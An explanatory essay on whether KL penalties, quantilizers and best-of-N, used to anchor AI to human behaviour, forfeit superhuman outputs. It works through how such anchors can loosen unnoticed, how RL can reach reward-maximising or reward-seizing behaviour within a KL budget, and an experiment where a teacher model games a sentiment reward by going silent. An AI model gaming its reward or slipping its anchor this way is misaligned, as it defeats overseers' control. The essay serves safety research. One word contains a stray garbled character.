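# Whether anchoring AI to human-like behaviour forfeits useful superhuman outputs

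## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Anchoring, in AI safety, means keeping an AI system's outputs close to what a model of human behaviour would produce. Language models learn from human writing, and people rarely write, or carry out, plans that end in catastrophe. The anchoring-based safety argument is that a system that stays near human behaviour should therefore rarely produce such plans either, even if its designers have described its goal badly. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this argument for systems that only imitate. They take six published arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each is mistaken.

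The main objection to anchoring AI to human-like behaviour is that it may make the AI less useful. Much of what people hope to get from a very capable system, such as a treatment no doctor has thought of or a proof no mathematician has found, is something people do not write. A constraint strict enough to prevent catastrophe may also prevent the system from producing these outputs.

### The prior, and ways of moving away from it

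Language model training begins with pre-training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes from the perspective of the AI company Anthropic. Developers give the model the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and train it to predict what comes next. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of any opening text. Those probabilities, before any selection or further training, are the *prior*. A good prior contains more than style. For example, Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

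The simplest way to use a prior is to prompt it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a condition in the sense of probability theory. The model predicts what text would most plausibly follow the prompt, given that the prompt exists somewhere in the world. Its output is still a draw from the prior, narrowed to the cases that fit the prompt.

Selection goes further. In best-of-N, a developer draws many outputs, scores each one and keeps the best. A more cautious method, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the top fraction q of the prior, ranked by score. With q = 0.01, it returns a random member of the best 1%. Both methods leave the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. With enough training, a system can routinely produce outputs that the prior would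 almost never have given.

An *anchor* is any constraint or penalty that limits this movement. The most common is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the system's output distribution has moved from the prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how this penalty behaves. A parameter β sets its strength, and the best policy for a given β is the prior reweighted towards high-scoring outputs. As β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that have nonzero probability under the prior. An output with zero probability under the prior stays at zero whatever its score. A developer can instead set a limit K on the KL divergence, or a ratio cap, which limits how many times more likely than before any output can become. A quantilizer has a built-in ratio cap of 1/q.

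In practice, an anchor may not tie a model closely to human behaviour, for two reasons. First, the reference model is usually a version that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, rather than the base model. Second, an anchor constrains the model only in the contexts where developers apply it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a KL penalty computed with a guardrail in the model's context puts no bound on how far the model moves from the reference in plain chat, where the guardrail is absent.

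A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a trained judge. An anchor responds only to how probable an output was, whereas a verifier responds to its content, so an output that the prior would give once in a billion draws can pass as easily as a common one. Verifiers are attractive because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to factor. Anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and check the product, but finding the factors is far harder. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the harmful mistake is to accept a bad output. The share of bad outputs that a verifier accepts is its false positive rate, written e for useless outputs and f for dangerous ones.

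### Rare texts and rare kinds of text

Every long text has a very low probability, so low probability alone does not make an output brilliant.

Suppose a model writes a correct 150-word proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and each word had a one-in-three chance given the words before it. The probability of that exact text is (1/3)¹⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷². Yet the model may answer correctly nine times out of ten, because an immense number of differently worded proofs are correct and their probabilities add up to 0.9. Now suppose someone asks for a 150-word proof of a statement that no mathematician has managed to prove. Any single correct text could again have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷², but far fewer such texts exist, and their probabilities might add up to one in a million.

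The two texts are equally improbable, and only the second belongs to a rare *kind*. The *tail* of the prior consists of kinds of output like this one, to which the prior gives very little total probability. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same idea in symbols. For a question x, the total probability of a correct answer is

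Z(x) = Σ r(x, y) π(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and r(x, y) is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if not. Two sums of this sort do most of the work in the debate about anchors. Let u be the total probability, under the prior, of a useful superhuman output, and d the total probability of a dangerous output that scores equally well.

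Both numbers depend on the prompt. A request that opens by describing a brilliant chemist makes good chemistry likelier than a bare request does. But RyanCarey (2021) pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a language model with a prompt is itself a kind of quantilizer, whose q equals the chance that a human would have written that prompt. That chance is minute for an elaborate or peculiar prompt, so any guarantee that starts from ordinary human text is very weak even before the model produces any output. Anyone claiming that some kind of output is rare, or that a system is close to human behaviour, therefore has to specify the starting point. In the examples that follow, u and d are probabilities given the prompt for the task.

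### The argument in steps

With these terms the objection to anchoring takes a few lines.

1. Useful superhuman outputs are rare under the prior: u is small. *(Disputed.)*
2. Dangerous outputs that score equally well are rare too, and not much rarer than the useful ones: d is small, but not far smaller than u. *(Disputed, the comparison with u most of all.)*
3. An anchor limits outputs by their rarity under the prior and takes no account of what they would do. *(Little disputed for the standard anchors.)*
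4. Therefore an anchor tight enough to exclude the dangerous outputs also excludes the useful ones.

For example, suppose u and d are both one in a million, and a ratio cap stops any output from becoming more than 1,000 times likelier. The chance of a dangerous output is then at most one in a thousand, which a developer might accept for some purposes, but the chance of a useful output is also at most one in a thousand. If the developer loosens the cap to 500,000, useful outputs can appear up to half the time, but so can dangerous ones, because the two score equally well and selection raises their chances together.

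The conclusion fails without the comparison in premise 2. If u stays at one in a million but d is one in a trillion, the loose cap of 500,000 still lets useful outputs appear half the time, while dangerous outputs appear at most once in two million draws. The argument therefore depends on the ratio of u to d, which cannot be inferred from the general observation that humans seldom do extraordinary things.

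The tradeoff appeared in print with the first formal proposal for an anchor. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, announced a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor that introduced quantilizers. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests taking the base distribution from human behaviour, so that each action's weight reflects the chance that a person would take it. If the goal were to cure cancer, a quantilizer might be able to lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. Humans would find that bizarre, so the base distribution gives it almost no weight and the quantilizer will probably not do it. MIRI acknowledged that agents that look for good strategies rather than the very best seem less likely to find extraordinary ones, "thereby reducing both the benefits and the risks"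 of AI beyond the human level. In the cancer example, the base distribution doesn't distinguish an unprecedented cure from an unprecedented atrocity, because humans don't ordinarily produce either.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) applied the point to language models. Jermyn imagined prompting a model with the words of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and reading the continuation as that person's plan. A single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. Drawing many samples and keeping the best gives more power, but the出 selected plans come from less and less typical authors, possibly including an AI that only pretends to be a good biologist. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying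 model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied in the comments that the right comparison is with systems that have no human model underneath. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than those systems when the training data are in fact safe and the task needs only light filtering. The reply is fair, but with it the commenter concedes most of the objection, because tasks that need only light filtering are those for which u is not small.

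The wiki article *Mild optimization* extends the same worry from single outputs to the course of history: if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to aim for something less good.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

Whether useful superhuman outputs are rare depends partly on how far they must exceed human performance. Hubinger and colleagues accept a ceiling for systems that only predict humans, but they set it high, at any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in something like five years. An ordinary person's single attempt is a poor guide to what lies below that ceiling. If careful prompting can reach most of what does, much valuable work is not in the tail, and the objection applies only to work above the ceiling.

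Researchers disagree about how rare dangerous outputs are. If Cohen and Hutter are right about pure imitators, d is very small and an anchor leaves a wide safety margin. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues nearly the opposite. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written down, given only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running human brains as fast software. Carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, he argues, because plans that succeed at very hard things tend to involve gathering resources and removing threats. On this view d is far larger than u among the outputs that work, and loosening an anchor mostly adds danger. The argument is weakest in its choice of distribution, because plans drawn from everything that could be written are different from plans drawn from a model of human authors.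 It applies to anchored systems only with Bensinger's further claim that a model able to imitate humans at that level would be an alien optimiser and not a human with some noise added.

The third premise is nearly a matter of definition, though there are attempts to avoid it. The 2026 work on capability retention splits the ordinary KL divergence into parts, one of which restrains the total probability of being correct. The usual anchor therefore ties the system's success rate directly to the prior's. The proposed method drops that part and constrains only how the system distributes its probability among answers that a verifier has accepted. It is meant to preserve old skills during training, not to prevent catastrophe, and it requires a verifier. Taylor suggested "targeted impact", which would require the quantilizer to have low impact in some restricted domain but not overall, and so gain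 more of the benefits of maximising than of the drawbacks. Jermyn wrote that he could not follow the argument for it and could not see where the improvement came from.

### Why lost usefulness is a safety problem

Even if people should give up superhuman chemistry for safety, the developers who would have to give it up are competing with one another, and a safe method protects nobody if they decline to use it. A safer method therefore has to perform well enough that developers would choose it over a less safe one, a condition called *competitiveness*. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split it into two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger calls the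 proposal to do nothing as unacceptable as an unsafe one because, although it creates no new danger, it leaves the world where it would have been anyway.

Anchors can fail on cost or on performance. A quantilizer built by sampling needs about 1/q draws for each answer, so a q of one in a thousand multiplies the running cost by a thousand. Jermyn judged this "likely uncompetitive" with training larger models for longer. Performance is the more serious problem, because more spending can't recover outputs that the anchor rules out. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether large numbers of human imitators, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman system. The post grants that even if they could, someone would still have to convince every serious laboratory to stop at imitation.

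Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful. They regard the human ceiling as their approach's main performance shortcoming, but not necessarily a fatal one, provided that systems below the ceiling can help make the next, stronger systems safe. The restriction would then be temporary, and the case for anchoring would depend on how much of the important work humans are capable of and how soon developers want the rest.

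The main reply to the objection is that a system may search for outputs that humans would very rarely produce, provided that a strong verifier accepts the good ones and rejects the others. Safety would then depend on how rarely the verifier accepts a bad output, rather than on closeness to human behaviour.

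## What the mathematics of anchors says about rare outputs

Given values for u and d, we can calculate how much danger an anchor lets through and how much usefulness it blocks. Both amounts depend heavily on the kind of anchor. A cap on how much more likely any single output can become protects far better than a limit on KL divergence, even when both allow the same useful work.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

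A q-quantilizer ranks all possible outputs by score. It keeps outputs from the top of the ranking until their prior probabilities add up to q, drops the rest, and divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. If one output straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability that fits.

Suppose a model would propose plan A with probability 0.02, plan B with probability 0.18 and plan C with probability 0.80, and that A scores best and C worst. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps all 0.02 of A's probability and 0.08 of B's, and drops C. It therefore chooses A 20% of the time, ten times as often as the model would, and B 80% of the time, a little over four times as often.

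The ratio cap of 1/q follows, because dividing by q is the only step that raises any probability. Jessica Taylor's main theorem follows in one line. Let c(y) be the hidden cost of output y, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Write π(y) for the prior probability of y and Q(y) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) Σ π(y) c(y).

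The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the prior's. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the prior's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designers don't need to know the cost. If c(y) is 1 for dangerous outputs and 0 for all others, the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous output to d/q, where d is the chance under the prior. By the same reasoning, the chance of a useful output is at most u/q, where u is the chance under the prior.

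Taylor also proved that nobody can do better with the same information. Suppose the designers want the expected hidden harm to stay within 1/q times the prior's, whatever that harm turns out to be. They must then cap every output at 1/q times its prior probability, because all of the harm might lie in a single output that exceeds the cap. A quantilizer gets the highest average score the cap allows by raising the best output to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. To do better, designers need to know more about the harm, for example from a checker that recognises some of the bad outputs. *Quantilization*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the optimality theorem is the best reason to study it.

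Taylor's "targeted impact" proposal may not escape this tradeoff. Jermyn wrote in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the condition at the end of Taylor's derivation looked exactly the same as the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so the proposal seemed to produce the same algorithm. If he is right, the limit on dangerous outputs is still d/q. Any improvement would have to come from a fact about the task, such as its hidden costs arising only in the restricted domain, rather than from a better anchor.

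The theorem caps expected cost at a multiple of the prior's expected cost, so the guarantee is useful only if the prior's expected cost is low. A reader of Jermyn's post argued that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem requires only that the average cost be finite. But if rare catastrophes make up nearly all of that average, nobody can estimate it from a sample of ordinary behaviour.

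Taylor et al. (2016) identify the choice of prior as the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the top 1% of the prior should be likely to solve the task, while a random draw from the whole prior should still be safe. The first requirement holds only if u, the probability that a draw from the prior solves the task, is around 1% or more. If u is one in a million, the designers have to sample from a much smaller top fraction q and accept a much weaker safety guarantee.

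### What a KL budget allows

KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and averages it over the system's own outputs. Consider any kind of output with prior probability p. The cheapest way to make it certain is to delete everything else and multiply each remaining probability by 1/p. The KL cost is then log(1/p) nats, and the ratio is 1/p. Raising the probability only part of the way, from p to a, costs at least

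a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the anchor produces a useful output with a probability u of one in a million. Making a useful output certain then requires a KL budget K of about 13.8 nats, or a ratio cap of a million, which a quantilizer with q = u provides. If the anchor's probability d of a disastrous output is also one in a million, the same budget or cap allows disaster to be certain.

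Now let d be a thousand times smaller, at one in a billion. Making a dangerous output certain would take 20.7 nats, which exceeds the budget of 13.8. But according to the formula, 13.8 nats is enough to make a dangerous output about 70% likely. The quantilizer with q = u produces a dangerous output at most one time in a thousand.

| Prior probability of a dangerous output (d) | Highest chance of danger with K = 13.8 nats | Highest chance of danger with q = one in a million |
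|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 100% | 100% |
| One in a billion | About 70% | 0.1% |
| One in a trillion | A little over 50% | One in a million |
| One in a quadrillion | About 42% | One in a billion |

The two columns differ because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability. When d falls a thousandfold, the quantilizer's risk also falls a thousandfold, but the KL divergence needed to make disaster certain rises by only 6.9 nats.

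A small KL budget also allows large changes in the probability of rare outputs. About 0.08 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times more likely, raising its probability to one in a hundred. The divergence stays small because the other 99% of the system's behaviour hardly changes. A developer who sees a divergence of 0.08 nats therefore can't conclude that the system behaves like the prior in the rare cases that matter most.

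These are worst cases, and a KL-anchored system need not reach them. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's prior probability by a factor that depends only on its score. If useful and dangerous outputs score equally well, they get the same factor, so the ratio of dangerous to useful outputs stays at d/u. Dangerous outputs would then make up half of the two kinds combined if d equals u, and about 0.1%, the same as for the quantilizer, if d is a thousand times smaller. The 70% figure applies to a system that uses its whole budget on dangerous outputs, which could happen if the score favoured them or if training did not reach the best policy.

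A KL penalty can also imply a ratio cap. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty of strength β makes no output more than e^(1/β) times likelier than the anchor does. The cap disappears if errors in the score can be arbitrarily large, and it isn't guaranteed for a policy that hasn't reached the optimum in training.

### Best-of-N has a ratio cap as well

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the prior is at most

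log N − (N − 1)/N.

The true value can be much lower. If a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of a million samples does not move the output away from the prior at all.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Others in the family give more weight to large increases in probability, and at the far end only the single largest increase counts. The bound there approaches log N, which means that no output becomes more than N times as likely as it was. This is because best-of-N can return an output only if it appears in one of the N draws, and N draws are at most N times as likely to include it as a single draw is.

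With a million draws from the prior (N), the KL divergence is at most 12.8 nats. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being useful (u), the chance that at least one is useful is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes three million draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous (d), the chance that any of the million is dangerous is about 0.1%. A system constrained only by a KL budget of 12.8 nats could produce a dangerous output up to about 65% of the time. Two systems can therefore be equally far from the prior in KL terms while the limits on their risk differ by a factor of 650.

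The objection to anchoring thus depends on the type of anchor as well as on the ratio d/u. When d is far smaller than u, a ratio cap can admit the useful outputs and keep out the dangerous ones. Even at such a ratio, a KL budget large enough for the useful outputs offers little protection in the worst case, though it may work well on average. The theorems don't supply the value of d/u, which depends on the prior and the task.

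A developer who sets a ratio cap too loosely also gets little warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the quantilizer's risk setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose d is one in a billion and dangerous outputs score slightly higher than useful ones. At q = one in a million, the chance of a dangerous output is 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in q multiplies that chance by ten, to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. The average score rises at every step, so a developer who watches only the score has no reason to stop cutting q.

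### When quantilizing beats imitating or optimising

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the prior, and as q approaches zero it maximises the score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when an intermediate value of q gives the best worst-case result.

Carey splits the true value of an output into its score and a hidden part that the score omits. He assumes that the hidden part, averaged over human demonstrations, amounts to a loss of at most k. The thought is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in practice. The best method depends on what else the designers know about the hidden part:

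- **Hidden benefits have a ceiling.** Quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If there are no hidden benefits at all, the guaranteed value is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. If there are hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because those benefits may lie among the outputs that the quantilizer drops.
- **Hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits do not.** Either optimising or imitating is best, depending on the numbers. An optimiser loses at most the largest possible hidden harm, and an imitator loses at most k on average.
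- **Neither has a limit.** Only imitation has any guarantee. Large hidden harms in human behaviour may be offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer can keep the harms while it drops the benefits.

The last case may be the realistic one for a system that acts freely in the world, since ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper identifies a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

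Carey also found that some mixtures of imitation and optimisation don't guarantee any limit on the hidden loss. For example, an algorithm might rank outputs by a weighted sum of their score and their resemblance to human behaviour, and always return the top one. That output then has a probability of one, even if its prior probability is almost zero. The ratio between the two probabilities has no limit, so the hidden loss has none either. Penalising improbable outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard than capping how much more probable the algorithm can make them.

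Even where hidden benefits have a ceiling, quantilizing is not always worthwhile. If there are no hidden benefits, moving from imitation to a 0.1-quantilizer raises the possible hidden loss from k to 10k, so the average score has to rise by more than 9k to compensate. This is likely only if some outputs are both fairly common among humans and much better than average.

For example, suppose that four outputs in five score 1, one in five scores 10, and k is 0.5. Imitation scores 2.8 on average and guarantees 2.3. A 0.2-quantilizer always scores 10, but its hidden loss could be as high as 2.5, so it guarantees 7.5. Now suppose that one output in a hundred scores 12 instead of 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would select only those outputs, but its hidden loss could be as high as 50, which leaves a guarantee of −38, worse than that of imitation.

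Useful superhuman outputs may have no sweet spot, because the objection's first premise is that they are very uncommon. With q = u = one in a million, the possible hidden loss is a million times k. To see what that means, let a useful superhuman output be worth V, and suppose that the only hidden loss is a disaster of size L, which happens with probability d under the prior. Then k = dL, and the guarantee is

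V − (d/u)L.

This is positive only if d/u is less than V/L. If the disaster is a thousand times as bad as the superhuman output is good, d has to be less than a thousandth of u. For a disaster as bad as human extinction, d/u has to be far smaller, and no one has a method for measuring d that precisely. Better prompting can help if it raises u more than it raises d.

Carey's guarantees also apply to an ideal quantilizer. A real one learns the prior from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximates the top fraction. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, and the results did not always match the theory.

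### How an anchor loosens unnoticed

Every bound so far compares a system with its prior. If the prior moves, or the developer applies the bound to the wrong unit, an anchor can look tight when it is not.

An improbable prompt shifts the prior before any selection begins. If a prompted model is a quantilizer whose q is the probability of the prompt, as Carey suggested, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. For example, a 40-word prompt in which each word had a one-in-ten chance given the words before it has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If one unprompted human text in a billion were dangerous, the theorem would limit the chance of danger after the prompt to 10³¹, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying a 0.01-quantilizer to the prompted model would multiply the bound by another hundred.

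An empty bound is not evidence of danger, because most 40-word prompts are about this improbable, including requests for soup recipes. But defenders of the anchoring-based safety argument need a separate reason to think that d is small given the particular prompt, and that reason is hardest to provide for prompts that ask for superhuman work.

Repeated rounds of selection also move the prior. A developer might quantilize a model, train a new model to imitate the results, and use the new model as the prior for another round. At q = 0.01, each round makes any output at most 100 times more likely and moves the system at most 4.6 nats from the previous model. After three rounds, the limit is 100³, or a million, and the divergence from the original prior can reach 13.8 nats. If the ranking of outputs stays the same, three rounds are equivalent to one round at q = 0.000001, because the system picks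 from the best 1% of the best 1% of the best 1%.

A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested something similar as a safer way to make progress. The developer would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist and feed the model's outputs back into training, so that its standard for pretty good biology rose over time. Jermyn thought this was at least better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but it did not reassure him much, because a continuous path could plausibly lead from a model of the median human to a very dangerous one. The arithmetic supports his concern, since small steps give no protection if nobody limits their total. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring each new model against the original prior, but they then lose the extra power that the rounds of training provided.

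A long plan can be extraordinary even if a human might well take each of its steps. Suppose a system quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.5, so that it avoids the worse half of what a human might do next. Over twenty steps, this can make a plan 2²⁰ (just over a million) times more likely than it would be if a human chose each step.

Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, where its human model would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 1 and each sale as a 0, and eventually runs the recorded file as software. The program's trades could then spell out any software, including a dangerous AI system. Coin flips would have practically no chance of producing that system, yet each of the program's trades is at most twice as likely as it would be under the human model.

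Stepwise selection is tempting because it takes less compute. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, choosing the best continuation one block of text at a time generally achieves a similar tradeoff between reward and KL divergence with N, the number of candidates per choice, ten times smaller. Fewer candidates are needed because the effects of the choices multiply across blocks. Choosing the best of four continuations at each of ten blocks takes forty short draws and can make a complete text up to 4¹⁰ times likelier, or just over a million. Reaching the same maximum by choosing among complete texts would require drawing about a million of them.

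There are two ways to restore a useful bound, and both have drawbacks. One applies when the steps are independent tasks and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each. The expected total is then still at most 1/q times the prior's. A system that answers unrelated questions might meet this condition, but a research programme would not, because its later steps build on earlier ones.

The alternative is to quantilize complete plans. With q = 1/8, choosing two steps separately can make a pair of actions 64 times likelier, whereas choosing the pair as a unit can make it at most eight times likelier. But the system then has to draw complete plans from the prior, and a plan that beats human performance at many successive stages may have a very small prior probability, which is again the problem of a small u.

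### A quantilizer's power in bits

We can also judge how far a quantilizer can go beyond its prior by comparing it with a perfect optimiser that has to specify its strategy in a limited number of bits. Up to a small constant, the two perform about equally well when the limit is log₂(1/q) bits. For q = one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary computer text.

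To see why, take an optimiser limited to n bits, and let s be the best strategy it can specify. Suppose the prior gives each n-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Then s alone makes up about that fraction of the prior, so everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ scores at least as well as s, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the optimiser.

The proof of the converse uses a short program that generates a long list of strategies sampled from the prior. The first 2ⁿ or so strategies very probably include one from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, and its position in the list takes about n bits to write down. An optimiser with slightly more than n bits can therefore specify a strategy that the quantilizer might have chosen.

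The equivalence assumes that a strategy can be specified by writing a computer program that produces it, or by an equivalent action such as walking to a computer and typing the program in. The first half of the argument also requires a prior that gives short descriptions a fair share of the probability, which a model of human behaviour may not do. People seldom type in and run arbitrary short programs, so the best 20-bit program could have a probability far below one in a million under such a model, and a quantilizer with q set to one in a million would usually miss it.

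Even if restrictions on an AI's output are an inadequate safeguard, the equivalence doesn't show that quantilizers are inadequate too, because it compares scores and Taylor's theorem is about hidden costs. The quantilizer limits its expected cost by spreading its choice over the whole top fraction, whereas the optimiser puts all of its probability on one strategy, however rare that strategy is under the prior.

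The comparison with short programs does point to a real weakness, because a short instruction, such as one to build a maximiser and follow its advice, can start something far more powerful than the process that selected it. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if its prior treats such delegation as bizarre. For example, if the human model would delegate in this way once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = one in a million would do so at most 0.1% of the time. This answer is weaker for work in which humans routinely build optimisers. Asked to design a better machine learning system, a good model of human researchers might propose an optimiser in its first draft.

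## Anchors learned from human data and errors in the reward

The prior in these bounds is a trained estimate of how likely a person is to write a given text, because nobody can look up the true probability. The estimate may be very good for things people often do and much too high for things they never do. Training on a flawed reward can then push a system towards behaviour whose probability was overestimated.

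### Close to the model, far from people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Training a model on human data reduces the divergence of people from the model. This heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to something people do, but barely penalises it for giving a small probability to something they never do. An anchor, however, needs to guarantee that the system will not do what people never do.

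Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(people‖model) is then about a millionth of a nat, too little to have much effect on training, even though KL(model‖people) is infinite. If this model is the anchor, a system that copies it exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the anchor and still takes the action one time in a million. A system with a KL budget of about 13.8 nats can take the action every time.

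The d in the earlier bounds is therefore the model's probability of producing a dangerous output, which can be much higher than the rate at which people produce one.

### What a cautious imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem in the 2024 paper concerns an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have generated the human data. Shorter programs start with more weight, and the imitator updates the weights as data come in. This method, called Solomonoff induction, can't run on a real computer, but it is a standard model of careful and open-minded prediction.

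Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be given an extra instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once event E has happened. Until E happens, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so no amount of human data counts against it. It has less weight only because it is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight. The instruction is fairly short even if the resulting behaviour is elaborate, because the program can search for a reward-maximising plan. If the instruction took 30 bits, the altered program would have about a billionth of the original's weight.

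Reinforcement learning can amplify that billionth. When E happens, the system switches to the reward-maximising behaviour, which adds at most 30 bits (20.8 nats) of KL divergence. Continuing the behaviour adds almost no more. Because the altered programs predicted each reward-seeking action, the imitator's weight shifts towards them, and it gives the next such action a high probability. The total KL divergence therefore doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

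To state the theorem, write ℓ(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ for the imitator, R for the reward function, and h for the history up to the moment when a new event E occurs. For any reward level g below the best achievable, there is a policy π that expects more than g and satisfies, with KL measured in bits,

KL(π ‖ ξ) < c + ℓ(R) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(g ξ(h)).

After any new event, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator. The distance depends on how briefly one can describe the reward, the event, and a number that the policy search takes as input. The constant c covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

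The bound doesn't depend on how safe the people in the data were, or on how much data there is. More data only makes simple new events scarcer, and does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

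The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal, and Cohen and colleagues argue for this separately. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the bound is in practice. If the extra code took 500 bits instead of 30, the bound would be about 347 nats, and the result would not be a concern for a developer who allowed much less than that over the system's whole lifetime. But developers often set penalties per token (a word or part of a word), and an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 347 nats after about 35,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total.

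A ratio cap reduces this problem without removing it. A quantilizer still limits the chance of danger to d/q, but it can't bring d back to zero once the altered programs have raised it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave like the idealised imitator by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open-weight model, served as the anchor and also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

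The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but found no setting that worked. Once the system found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the system from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three systems with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

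With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and when both were silent, many such replies fit into 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was not enough to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but the teacher still used most of it to move towards silence.

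Both systems used much of their KL budget in the first few replies, as the theory predicts. Once the transcript showed a few silent exchanges, the base model itself gave a high probability to more silence. In longer episodes, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower.

The researchers then asked another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

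| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain even if its prior probability was only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering lines such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained system was further from people than from the model of people. This is a guess, though. Mixtral presumably learned from web text, which includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so silence may be less unusual in its data than in real classrooms.

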